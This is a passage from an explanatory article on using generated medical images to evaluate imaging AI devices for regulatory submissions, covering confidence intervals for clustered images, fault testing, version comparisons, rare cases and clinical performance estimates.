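| Patients | Images per patient | Total images | Effective cases | Margin of error (points) |
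|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 50 | ±6.0 |
| 50 | 40 | 2,000 | 62 | ±5.4 |
| 500 | 4 | 2,000 | 588 | ±1.8 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 | ±1.0 |

The correlation has to come from the device's actual results, and it may differ between devices. Testers can avoid estimating it by using a bootstrap. They draw 50 patients at random with replacement, keep all 40 images of each patient drawn, recalculate the sensitivity, and repeat this a few thousand times. The spread of these sensitivities gives the interval. Drawing individual images instead would reproduce the misleading ±1.0.

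Reich and colleagues suggest that synthetic data may help estimate confidence intervals through bootstrapping and Monte Carlo simulation. The intervals are valid only if the analysis accounts for how many patients the data came from. This is difficult with images generated from random numbers, because they have no parent patient to group them by. The patients in the generator's training set still limit how much information the images contain, but the formula above can't be applied directly.

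The margin also covers only random variation in which patients were chosen. If the generator makes every tumour slightly too bright, the measured sensitivity will be too high, and adding more patients will not reduce that error.

### Finding faults

Generated images are most convincing as evidence of a fault, because a single valid failure can be enough to act on. Under the device regulations that the FDA cites, manufacturers are already expected to identify hazards in both normal and fault conditions. Simulating motion, noise and wrong exposure is a practical way to do this for imaging AI. The test images don't need to include each fault as often as it occurs in practice, but the manufacturer will need to know how often it occurs to estimate the risk.

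The reference standard is also a smaller problem here than in other uses. If a device fails on 60 of 2,000 edited X-rays, radiologists can review those 60 and discard any in which the edit hid or changed the disease. In the remaining failures, the device disagrees with the radiologists. But reviewing only the failures doesn't give a reliable failure rate, because some of the 1,940 apparent successes may also have wrong labels.

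A test that finds no failures is much weaker evidence than a test that finds one. The search may have been too narrow, or the manufacturer may have trained the device on the same image faults, which raised scores in the MedMNIST-C experiments. A manufacturer that finds a failure and retrains the device should therefore retest it on image faults made in another way and, if possible, on patient images.

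Many devices have a quality check that rejects poor images, which can make the devices look more robust than they are. Suppose a device receives 1,000 blurred X-rays of patients with cancer, rejects 300 and finds the cancer in 665 of the other 700. Its sensitivity on the accepted images is 95%, but it found only 66.5% of all the cancers. The FDA recommends reporting how many images the quality check rejects and calculating a worst case that assumes the device got all of them wrong. Rejecting a badly blurred X-ray may be the right response if staff can retake it, so both figures are useful.

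Generated images can also be used to test a device against deliberate attacks. They only need to be images that an attacker could make and insert into the hospital's system. The result belongs with the cybersecurity evidence, along with the attacker's assumed access, the perturbation budget and the number of attempts.

### Comparing versions of a device

Manufacturers update their software, and the FDA wants to know how the released version differs from the one they tested. Running both versions on the same generated images is an easy way to find where the released version performs worse. Reich and colleagues also list comparing models under standard conditions as a possible use of synthetic data.

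Using the same images for both versions makes the comparison more precise, because easy and difficult cases affect both. Suppose the old version is right on 900 of 1,000 independent images and the new one on 920. Separate sets of 1,000 images would give a difference of 2.0 points with a margin of about ±2.5, which could easily be chance. Now suppose both versions read the same images and disagree on 60 of them, with the new version right on 40 and the old one on 20. The margin is

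$$\frac{1.96}{1{,}000}\sqrt{60-\frac{(40-20)^2}{1{,}000}} \approx 0.015$$

or ±1.5 points, so the improvement is probably real for images of this kind. If several images come from the same patient, the margin must be wider.

The generated images also should not favour either version, but they often do. Adversarial images computed to fool the old version will make the new one look more robust even if it is just as fragile, because some of the patterns won't work on it. A fair comparison needs a separate attack on each version, with the same perturbation budget and number of steps. A version trained on images from the generator used for the test also has an advantage.

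When a manufacturer compares several versions of a device on the same images, luck can inflate the best score. Suppose it tries ten versions, each with a true sensitivity of 90%, on images equivalent to 500 independent cases. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best one will score about 92.1% on average. With images equivalent to only 62 cases, it will score about 95.9%. Versions of the same device usually make many of the same errors, so the inflation would be smaller in practice, but not zero. The manufacturer should choose a version on one set of images and report its performance on a set not used for the choice.

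New random seeds from the same generator don't fully solve this, because the developer may have tuned the device to the generator's style. Public benchmarks have a similar weakness in that their test cases can end up in the training data. Innolitics reports that the FDA's discussion paper lists this contamination as a problem, along with saturation (scores too close to perfect to separate products) and poor representativeness. An independent body could guard against contamination by keeping its images secret, and could limit how often each manufacturer may test on them.

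An independent comparison applies only to the conditions in the images, and its ranking may be unreliable even for those. This was probably the case for classifiers facing the same scanner change in the experiments by Stammel and colleagues. A small advantage on generated images is therefore a reason to test both versions on patients, and a large new failure is a reason to delay the update.

### Covering rare cases

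Manufacturers most need extra images for rare cases. A test set may contain no patients with an unusual tumour, an uncommon implant or a particular combination of two diseases. Reich and colleagues accept testing such cases as a reason to use synthetic data, since such data can help estimate performance in rare but dangerous situations.

A generator also needs examples to learn from. If it is trained on images of three patients with a rare tumour, it may produce 1,000 variations on those three, but nobody can calculate from them what a fourth patient's tumour would have looked like. A simulator can produce cases unlike those of the available patients if experts understand the anatomy well enough, but it will then reproduce their assumptions. It is easier to combine features that are each common in the training data. A generator trained on many images of chest drains and many of healthy lungs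 can put the two together, as RadEdit did, even if the original dataset has few patients with both.

The label is also harder to check for a rare disease than for a common one. The FDA asks manufacturers to describe the uncertainty of their reference standard, and a tumour added to an image has no biopsy result. Radiologists can say whether it looks like the disease, but few may have seen enough real cases to judge. The submission should include their disagreement.

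Even a few real cases can show that an estimate from generated images is badly wrong, though they can't confirm that it is accurate. Suppose a device finds 95% of 1,000 generated tumours but only 6 of 10 real ones. If its true sensitivity were 95%, a result that bad would occur about once in a thousand times, so the generated tumours are almost certainly too easy. If the device instead finds all 10 real tumours, the result is consistent with the generated estimate, but the 95% confidence interval for its real sensitivity still extends down to 69%.

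If a device performs poorly on plausible generated cases, the manufacturer should look for real ones or limit the device's use. The FDA recommends that labelling describe known limitations, such as training data that included few patients with a rare form of a disease. Good performance on generated cases doesn't justify removing such a warning.

### Estimating clinical performance

Estimating sensitivity and specificity in patients is the most ambitious use of generated images and the one with the least support. A manufacturer could test every combination of age, sex, scanner and disease without waiting for patients. Some evidence supports this use. The FDA's simulated breast trial reproduced the result of a clinical study, and CT slices generated by Ibrahim and colleagues gave better estimates for small patient groups than a small real test set did.

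An accurate performance estimate requires images with the right mix of patients, tumours as easy or difficult to see as real ones, and correct labels for the successes as well as the failures. The FDA wants validation to show that the device works reliably in its target population. ScoreCard can help document how generated images differ from patient images, but it has no pass mark linked to the error of a performance estimate.

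The FDA says that the main test of imaging software that assists doctors is usually a reader study, which compares doctors' performance with and without the software. Generated images used in such a study would have to affect doctors as patient images do. But in Tordjman's study, some radiologists noticed that a set contained generated X-rays before anyone told them, and a doctor who suspects this may read the images differently.

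Generated results can still go into the submission as a supplement if the manufacturer reports them separately. Suppose a device finds 170 of 200 real cancers (85%) and 1,900 of 2,000 generated ones (95%). Pooling them gives a sensitivity of 94.1%, which mostly reflects the device's performance on generated cancers. If the results were reported separately, a reviewer would see the ten-point gap and ask whether the generated cancers were too easy to detect.

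Manufacturers could resolve some of the remaining uncertainty after the device is on sale. Reich and colleagues write that regulators may accept gaps in the evidence if the manufacturer collects data later, and encourage manufacturers to do so over the five years before recertification. Innolitics quotes the FDA as considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. This approach suits common diseases, for which real results accumulate quickly. A hospital that sees two cases of a rare tumour a year would have only ten after five years, so manufacturers would need to pool results from many hospitals. Any errors in the meantime could harm patients.
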